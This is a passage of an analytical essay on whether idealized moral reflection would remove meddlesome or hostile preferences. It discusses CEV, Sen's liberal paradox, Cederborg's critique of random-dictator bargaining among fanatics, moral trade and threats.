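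The argument applies to any want that is never fully satisfied, kind or not. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want ever more shrines to themselves, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Others might want to own galaxies for their own sake, which MacAskill, in his summary of the essay, compares to collecting stamps. People might also want as many others as possible to worship correctly or live in properly ordered families. Someone who was once too busy earning a living to care about distant communities could then devote a fortune to changing them.

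Some meddlesome preferences take only limited spending to satisfy. If a man wants only to separate one distant sibling couple, he has nothing more to spend on once they part. An ideal for everyone's family life has no such limit, especially if its supporters can keep creating new people who live by it. But a limited preference can still be dangerous, because a very rich person can easily afford to satisfy it.

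Today's billionaires provide some evidence. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, they own about $16 trillion between them. At a return of 5% they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. So personal wants seem to run out much more slowly than the argument requires. That weakens both the hope that wealth makes people generous and the fear that it turns them into crusaders. But billionaires are a weak guide to a future in which people might be millions of times richer, and their charitable giving doesn't show how much they spend on political or religious causes.

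People in rich countries still regulate how others enjoy themselves. MacAskill notes that most of these countries have made MDMA and psychedelic drugs illegal, though someone who valued only pleasure might consider them the best goods available. Supporters of these bans usually cite harm, so they may not be acting on a meddlesome preference. But the example fits the general point that wealth can settle disputes about who gets what without settling disputes about how anyone should live. An outsider who objects to the siblings doesn't want their property, so making him richer won't satisfy him.

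### Morality as a competition for status

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that most people use moral reflection to find out what is right. He thinks many researchers who hope to align AI with human values assume that other people are as eager as they are to correct their own moral beliefs. He finds a more accurate picture in Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which describes morality as a competition to gain standing by displaying virtue. Storr cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. He also describes how the birth-control campaigner Marie Stopes, whom many still honour as a feminist hero, wrote that the community had an urgent duty to stop "tainted" people from becoming parents.

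If Storr is right, a person who asks an AI for help becoming more moral may want help winning. Dai suggests that part of what such people mean by "more moral" may be having fewer doubts about their present beliefs. An AI that gave them what they wanted would make them more certain and more impressive without making them wiser. Dai writes that part of him is more frightened of many futures in which AI does what people want than of one in which it wipes out all life.

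One reply was that everyone plays status games, including philosophers, who merely belong to a group that rewards careful argument. Dai agreed, and said that AI might disrupt that group's game too.

The same critic argued that people's real values are largely inborn and that most of their moral talk is strategic. On this view, people care a lot about themselves and those close to them, and very little about what happens far away. An AI that acted on these values rather than the talk could give everyone a private utopia, and few would mind what went on in the others. Dai asked what would stop people from filling their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to dominate. The critic would forbid copying existing people without their consent, but conceded that some utopias might contain invented underlings, and still thought this far better than extinction.

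If the critic is right, idealized reflection could dissolve the outsider's objection to the siblings, because he condemned them mainly to impress his neighbours. But Yudkowsky wants extrapolated people to have grown up together, so they would still have neighbours to impress. Also, not everyone can gain status at once, so people who had everything else might compete harder for it, and condemning strangers would still be an easy way to do so. The private utopias would be worse for the servants, because a master could have a new household of them made to order.

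The organ donations are weak evidence for any of this. A donor may give a kidney to his sister because he loves her, and he can hardly do it anonymously. People may also start defending a view for status and later come to believe it, so someone's original motive for an objection does not show what reflection would do to it.

### Distrusting everyone

People who fear AI often argue that an AI whose values were only slightly wrong would, with enough power, produce a worthless future. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to AIs. Yudkowsky expects an AI to go astray because, he argues, reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An AI that thought hard about its goals could therefore settle on any of a vast number of consistent ones. Carlsmith observes that human minds are also a jumble of half-consistent motives, and that different people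 start with different motives.

Carlsmith has friends who would be happy to see people spend eternity in machines that give them perfect experiences. Yudkowsky has written that a future without boredom or contact with reality would lose nearly all its value. If these friends kept their view after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith calls the claim that they would all agree in the end a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

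A person who trusts only values exactly like his own should also distrust himself next year, since reading a book or falling in love may have changed his values by then. In the end he could trust only his present self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-making AI. He uses the regress to show that something is wrong with asking whether one would like the world another person would create with unlimited power. People have never had to agree on that, because they have limited one another's power. But he adds that a balance of power is not enough, since people who care about good things need some power to protect those things.

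A commenter argued that the suspicious reasoning would also count against every birth, since each one adds someone with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's influence. Yet few people think they would be better off among 800 million people than among eight billion.

This matters because distrust, like hatred, can lead people to oppose another way of life. Suppose an outsider doesn't want to change the siblings' community but believes its members would abolish his own way of life if they gained power. He then has a reason to weaken them first, and they have the same reason to weaken him. Reflection could make this worse by showing both sides how deeply they disagree.

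### Being nice to people who want something else

Carlsmith offers an alternative in *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is an AI that makes paperclips and would take people apart for raw materials. A nice person, in Carlsmith's sense, treats the fact that others want something as a reason in itself, even if he thinks it's pointless. He also respects boundaries, such as people's control over their bodies, homes and property.

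Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with neatly sorted boxes of them. Their neighbours listen to noise music, collect stamps, drink in front of bad television or practise Mormonism. Many moral theories rank whole worlds as better or worse, and all these people may be wasting their time according to such a ranking. Carlsmith calls the wish to correct them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what others do in a space that is properly theirs. A liberal leaves the paperclip lovers alone if they aren't hurting anyone.

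Boundaries don't protect everything that happens behind them. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and Carlsmith thinks human rights abuses can justify crossing a national border. He notes that people usually justify crossing one boundary as a way to stop someone from violating another. Yudkowsky's own examples fit this pattern. The humans in *Three Worlds Collide* consider using force against aliens that eat terrified children, not aliens that waste their lives on something dull.

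This gives a clear answer in both cases. The siblings are inside their own boundary, so the outsider should leave them alone however far apart reflection has taken them. The masters are violating the servants' boundaries, and Carlsmith says his tolerance does not cover people who demand to own suffering slaves. But the answer depends on where the outsider thinks the boundaries lie. The masters may say that the household is the basic unit, so outsiders who free the servants are violating its boundary. Carlsmith admits that liberalism takes sides on such questions, and he doesn't claim that everyone would adopt it after reflection.

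Carlsmith also tests his view on a harder version of the paperclip story. In this version, the paperclip lovers come to own most of the universe through hard work and cooperation, without cheating or threatening anyone. Everybody else keeps a large and secure home, but nearly all the other resources become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks competing with such people for unclaimed galaxies is very different from defending oneself against murderers and doesn't justify the same methods. He argues that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to be the same.

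### Living together without agreeing

Seeking agreement may be the wrong aim, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Societal and technological progress*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. In their view, a theory of how AI should behave can likewise drop the convergence axiom and treat disagreement as permanent.

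Leibo and colleagues take their alternative picture from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Each community is a patch with its own rules. Courts, parliaments, customs and habits of compromise are the stitches, which can hold even if people never agree on the values behind them. A person may obey a ruling he dislikes because he accepts the judge's authority, because he fears punishment, or because everyone else obeys. Leibo and colleagues therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

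Leibo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that reflection would separate good objections from bad ones. The political theorist Michael Walzer distinguishes "thin" moral principles, which most cultures share, from "thick" ones that belong to a particular way of life. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't tell by introspection which of their rules are thin and which are thick, because they learned all of them in the same way and see others punished for breaking any of them. An outsider may be equally certain that siblings must not have sex with each other and that nobody should be born subject to a master, but he can't tell from his certainty whether either rule is more than a local custom.

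But he can also ask the servants whether they want to leave and the siblings whether they want to part, and he can find out how other societies have treated such people. Leibo and colleagues would answer that what counts as good evidence also varies between cultures. That is true of some evidence, but people in most cultures would understand that a servant who runs away wants to leave.

Their factual claim is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Experiments on persuasion and surveys of changing values are mostly consistent with this. But none of this evidence concerns people who have reflected for centuries. It therefore gives a better reason not to rely on eventual agreement than to rule it out, though the difference hardly matters for institutions that have to work next year.

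Leibo and colleagues mainly want to solve the problem of conflict at the borders between communities. One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The siblings' distant community has hardly any border with the outsider's, so the two can coexist by staying apart. Hereditary servitude may cause no conflict at the border either, if the masters trade honestly and keep the peace. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes" and allow for widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but they defend these condemnations as practical rules that protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. Someone who objects to the servitude would say that it is wrong even if it threatens nobody else's peace, and that the servants should have a say in what living together means.

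## What a few hostile preferences can do to a collective decision

Communities that leave one another alone still have to settle some things together, including how much say the servants get. Suppose reflection left one person in a hundred wanting to punish or control the rest. A majority vote would easily defeat that wish. But majority voting also lets 51 people do as they like to the other 49, so philosophers and economists have designed procedures that protect minorities through personal rights, unanimity or bargaining. Some of these procedures give a hostile few influence far out of proportion to their numbers. Under those procedures, it matters a great deal whether reflection removes every hostile preference or only most of them.

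### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a novel

Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Liberals think some matters are each person's own business. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed that these two ideas can conflict when people have preferences about each other's private lives. His example was *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that a British jury had cleared of obscenity ten years earlier.

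There is one copy of the book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, because the thought of Prude's discomfort amuses him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

| Comparison | Who settles it | Which option wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it, or nobody does | Prude, because it is his own reading | Nobody reads it |
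| Lewd reads it, or nobody does | Lewd, for the same reason | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it, or Lewd does | Both, because they agree | Prude reads it |

Every option loses to one of the others. If nobody reads the book, society overrides Lewd's choice to read it. If Lewd reads it, both men would have preferred that Prude read it. If Prude reads it, society overrides his choice not to.

Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can always pick a best option, work for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and also let at least two people each decide between one pair of options. Geist (2009) proves the theorem by cases in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. Suppose the first person decides between x and y, and the second between z and w.

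1. If both people decide between the same two options, they may simply disagree, and the two rights contradict each other.
2. If the pairs share one option, the preferences can run as they do for Prude and Lewd, whose pairs share the option that nobody reads.
3. If all four options differ, let the first person rank them w, x, y, z and the second y, z, w, x. By right, x beats y and z beats w. Both people prefer w to x and y to z. So x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x.

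In a larger society, the same proof works if everyone else shares the preferences on which the two people agree.

The conflict disappears if one of the two men stops meddling. If Prude came to care mainly about not reading the book himself, he would no longer prefer reading it to letting Lewd read it. The two would then have no unanimous preference, so Lewd would read the book. Among billions of people, a single tolerant person could break the unanimity in the same way. CEV doesn't offer that protection, because its 2004 rules let the AI act on much less than unanimous agreement.

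### Ways out of the conflict

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should waive a right when using it would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is the result Prude likes least. Geist points out that Prude does better to waive his right and read it himself. Chang thinks this fits liberalism well, because a right people can waive protects those who want its protection without forcing it on anyone else.

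The bargain is hard to keep, though. If there are plenty of copies, each is tempted to cheat, because Prude would rather not read the book whatever Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read it whatever Prude does. If both cheat, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, which both like less than the bargain. Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that this makes the case a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off. Someone would have to check that Prude was reading and Lewd wasn't, and that much surveillance is at odds with the bargain's purpose of preserving liberty. Breyer and Gardner (1980), in *Liberal paradox, game equilibrium, and Gibbard optimum*, found that voluntary cooperation doesn't by itself guarantee a solution.

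Julian Blau preferred to limit the rights. In 1975 he defined "meddlesome" narrowly, as caring more about another person's private choice than about one's own. Prude ranks nobody reading the book first, reading it himself second and Lewd reading it last. He is meddlesome because he ranks Lewd reading it further below nobody reading it than he ranks reading it himself. Lewd is meddlesome too. When everyone is meddlesome, Blau would suspend their rights, leaving only their agreement that Prude should read the book rather than Lewd.

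This penalizes people whose meddling is well meant. An abolitionist may care more about whether strangers keep servants than about anything in his own private life, and by Blau's measure that makes him a meddler. One could answer that keeping a servant isn't the master's private choice, because it involves the servant too. But then the important question is what counts as private, and Blau's measure presupposes an answer.

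Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights limit the options society chooses among, but don't rank them. People use their rights to settle certain facts, and society chooses among whatever possibilities remain. Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it, and society has nothing left to choose. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, note that the economists who developed this idea didn't claim that it removes Sen's conflict. Prude and Lewd would both still have preferred something else. Somebody also has to decide who gets which rights. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker who claims a right to smoke in a public space and a non-smoker who claims a right to clean air. A master's claim to run his household conflicts in the same way with a servant's claim to leave it.

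### Filtering preferences before counting them

Another approach is to leave some preferences out of the count. Chang recounts a comparison Sen used to show why people's motives might matter. In one society, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich one, and the poor man enjoys it. Suppose each man is as satisfied in one society as in the other. A rule based only on satisfaction would rate the two societies equally.

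The political theorist Robert Goodin named this approach in his essay "Laundering Preferences" (1986). He distinguished output filters, such as a bill of rights that blocks certain results however many people want them, from input filters, which remove certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Goodin argued that respect for people is the reason to count their preferences, so it makes little sense to count a wish to degrade somebody. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice is an input filter.

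Sen's own proposal, from 1976, lets people filter their own preferences. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, sets it out formally. A "liberal" in Sen's sense asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with what other people want within their own protected spheres. Applied to the novel, it works like this:

1. Prude's choice about his own reading puts nobody reading above Prude reading. Lewd's choice about his puts Lewd reading above nobody reading. Together they give the order: Lewd reads, nobody reads, Prude reads.
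2. Suppose that Lewd is a liberal. He still finds the idea of Prude reading the book funny, but that preference conflicts with the order, so he asks society to ignore it.
3. The two men's preference for Prude over Lewd no longer counts as unanimous, and Lewd reads the book.

Sen proved that one such liberal is enough, however many people there are, provided that the rights themselves don't conflict. He doesn't have to give up any preference about his own life. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection will make people tolerant, because reflection would have to succeed with only one person. But the result depends on the Pareto principle's requirement of unanimity, and under other procedures a single person can do just as much harm.

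### Bargaining in the shadow of a random dictator

In the parliament that Arbital proposes for CEV, every person has a delegate who knows what that person would want on reflection. The delegates bargain on the assumption that, if they fail to agree, a vote drawn at random will decide everything. The AI never draws one, but the assumption is meant to make a 51% majority negotiate with the other 49% rather than ignore them.

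In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) identifies a serious flaw in this arrangement. Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get something they prefer, and the other delegates must treat each such vote as a real chance of it happening. So most of the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment. That punishment can still be appalling, as long as a clever AI can think of a much worse one.

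In a note he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, and the other 99% would create a heaven worth +1. If nobody creates anything, the result is worth 0. An ordinary person whose delegate fails to reach an agreement can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand that the AI use practically all of the world's resources as they wish, in return for giving up their chance of creating hell. The other 99% gain by accepting, even if they are left with almost nothing.

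The outcome depends on how many fanatics there are and on how much worse their hell is than heaven is good:

| Share of fanatics | Value of their hell to others | An ordinary person's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 |
| 1% | −100 | 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 |
| 1% | −1,000 | 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 |
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 |
| 0.1% | −10,000 | 0.999 − 10 = −9.001 |

When fanatics are ten times rarer but their hell is no worse, they can extract only about a tenth of the value of heaven. If their hell is also a hundred times worse, they can make ordinary people accept a future worth −9, which is nine times as bad as heaven is good. Greater cruelty can therefore make up for having fewer votes, while people who want to hurt others only a little can't demand much.

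Hare expected a fanatic's desire to lose because the victims' suffering would outweigh it. In this parliament, their suffering strengthens the fanatic's position, because the more they dread the punishment, the more they will give up to avoid it. The arrangement that lets a small group of animal lovers protect animals also lets a small group of persecutors extract concessions from everyone else by threatening punishment.

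Yudkowsky agreed that this was "more-than-sufficient reason" to give up the random dictator as a starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably clever enough to implement CEV. His concession leaves open what should replace the random dictator.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes changing which preferences the AI counts. The AI would count someone else's preference about Steve, an ordinary person, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI's counting it. The same rule would apply to everyone. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates could no longer use it as a threat.

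This is another input filter, but unlike Dworkin's or Harsanyi's, it partly depends on the person the preference is about. It would keep an outsider's disgust from counting against the siblings, and a master's wish to be served from counting against the servants.

 

The rule is a weaker safeguard against people who mean well. It lets in anyone who sincerely wants to separate the siblings for their own good, and perhaps an inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls. Cederborg thinks that any common-sense reading of "concern" would exclude the fanatics. That is probably true of those who want heretics to suffer forever, but less clearly true of those who think a little suffering now will save the heretics.

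Preferences about several people at once are also difficult. An abolitionist's wish that the servants go free expresses concern for the servants, but it is also about their masters, who would not approve of it. If the masters can veto it, the rule protects servitude. Avoiding that requires deciding whom the wish is really about, which is again the question of what belongs to whose private sphere.

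### Majorities, sums and vetoes

Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the trouble goes well beyond the random dictator. One example is an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be quite nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would do it, even though the majority hardly cares. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak preference would leave the minority alone, because persecution is difficult and might start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove both the difficulty and the risk.

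Adding up everyone's preferences has a different weakness. To stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating, one method rescales each person's scores so that they all vary equally across the options. Suppose Bob gives one option the top score and every other option the bottom score. Most people like many options and dislike many others. With a million options, rescaling makes Bob's favourite worth about 1,000 points more to him than anything else, while someone who likes half the options and dislikes the rest has a gap of only 2 points. Bob can outvote nearly 500 such people. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options, and an AI could consider so many possible futures that he would outvote everyone alive.

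A seemingly safer rule, a veto, would let the AI do only what makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that this would leave the AI with no permissible action, because among billions of people somebody will object to anything it might do, including doing nothing.

One critic answered with a small example. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and the AI can make twenty more. The fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he likes one of his own. If he gets eleven cakes and the heretics get one each, he is ahead by two, and everyone gains. The division is unfair, but nobody is tortured. Cederborg replies that some fanatics won't trade. His Bob, now a stern moralist, thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world ruled by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without one, however many cakes he gets. If one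 heretic, Dave, refuses to be punished, Bob and Dave can between them block every option.

Cederborg's most revealing case involves no hatred. A different Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wishes he were the sort of person who didn't. They agree with him about everything else, feel as strongly about the habit as he does, and have no views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave. If it instead gives him a real say over preferences about himself, it will leave him alone, but Cederborg concludes that it is then no longer simply carrying out the group's will. The siblings are in much the same position, because even if reflection removed all hatred of them, it might leave a widespread, mild wish that they were different.

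### Would reflection cure the fanatic?

These examples would matter much less if nobody remained a fanatic after reflection. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* suggests that people overestimate how depraved their enemies are, much as true-crime podcasts exaggerate the depravity of criminals. The critic with the cakes gave reasons to think Bob would change. Heresy might mean nothing to someone who knew the truth about the universe. Bob already lives in a world where heretics go unpunished, and he tolerates trade that benefits them. The critic still gave a 20% chance that people like Bob would leave the AI with no permissible action, which is high for a procedure that might decide everyone's future.

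Cederborg thinks Bob's outlook combines ordinary attitudes. Many people believe that someone in a particular position has a duty to act, as a trained firefighter does at a burning house. Many believe that a single outrage can make a person unethical whatever he does later, just as a murderer remains a murderer. Many care who holds power, apart from how that person uses it. Because Bob gets from the unpunished heretic to his verdict on the AI without weighing anything, Cederborg expects him to find little to correct on further reflection. In a 2024 comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg adds that people who sincerely try to do good can be very dangerous to others, and mentions the Chinese Cultural Revolution.

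The parts of Bob's outlook may be common, but that doesn't show that the whole outlook is common or would survive reflection. Many people who share those parts also believe in mercy and proportion, and reflection could lead them to weigh those beliefs against Bob's. But Cederborg's argument only requires that very few people keep such an outlook. If reflection changed the minds of all but one person in a billion, about eight fanatics would remain among eight billion people, and any one of them could block a decision under a rule that lets anyone veto anything.

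Another reader replied in 2026 that fanatics are unlikely to matter in practice. This reader guessed that no human would still want eternal torture after reflection, and argued that true fanatics are in any case so rare that their votes would count for little. The table shows that a worse hell can make up for fewer fanatics, so rarity alone is not a full answer. But the reader also argued that although evolution may have made the worst suffering far more intense than the greatest happiness, people could design future minds in which the two are about equal. Then hell would be worth −1 rather than −100, and fanatics who made up 1% of the population could extract only about 2% of the value of heaven.

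The reader wasn't very confident of either argument. The second would also do little for people who keep the minds they have now, and fanatics could ask for victims who suffer more. Excluding fanatics would be more direct. The reader worried that excluding anybody makes it harder for people to agree on what an AI should do, and could even lead to war, though fanatics are so unpopular that excluding them might be fairly safe. Excluding everyone with a meddlesome preference would be much less safe, since that would probably be most people.

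### Trade and threats

Most surviving objections would be much milder than Bob's, and people might be able to bargain over them. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care less about. Annie cares about recycling and an ordinary man, also called Bob, cares about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. On a larger scale, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way and those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it wants.

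A mild objection is cheap to buy off. Suppose separating the siblings is worth 4 to an outsider, and staying together is worth 10 to each of them. If he had the right to decide, they could pay him 5 to leave them alone, and all three would be better off than if he separated them. If the siblings had the right to decide, he would have to offer them more than 20 to part, and he wouldn't. They stay together in both cases, but in the first they have to pay the outsider for permission to live together. Someone who expected such payments would also have a reason to cultivate objections.

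Trade can help victims too. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid the slave-owners £20 million. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that a minority who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, if good treatment is cheap. They expect less from trade between people who care about the same thing in incompatible ways. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have little to offer each other, though either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. People with rival ideals of family life might find it just as hard to make a deal.

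Someone who cares enough about victims to pay for their protection can also be blackmailed with threats to harm them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he pays, he may think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Masters could threaten their servants to extort an outsider in the same way, but only if he cares about the servants. In the illustrative sum, reflection raised the weight he gives them from 0.2 to 1, so he is willing to pay up to five times as much to prevent a given harm to them, and a blackmailer can demand five times as much.

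Threats could do great damage even if people seldom carried them out. Suppose 1% of all resources went into harms a hundred times as bad as the goods the same resources could produce. The total value would be 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, the same as under the random dictator. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people with decent values could lose most of what they own to extortion, since they may be less willing to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that it would last.

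Such a system would also have to distinguish threats from offers. A master who has always kept twenty servants and agrees to free them for a price is making an offer. If he takes on ten more because he has heard that a rich outsider buys people's freedom, he is making a threat. To tell these apart, a court would need to know what he would have done if no one had cared about the servants, but a master who expected buyers could take on the extra ten before the first one arrived.
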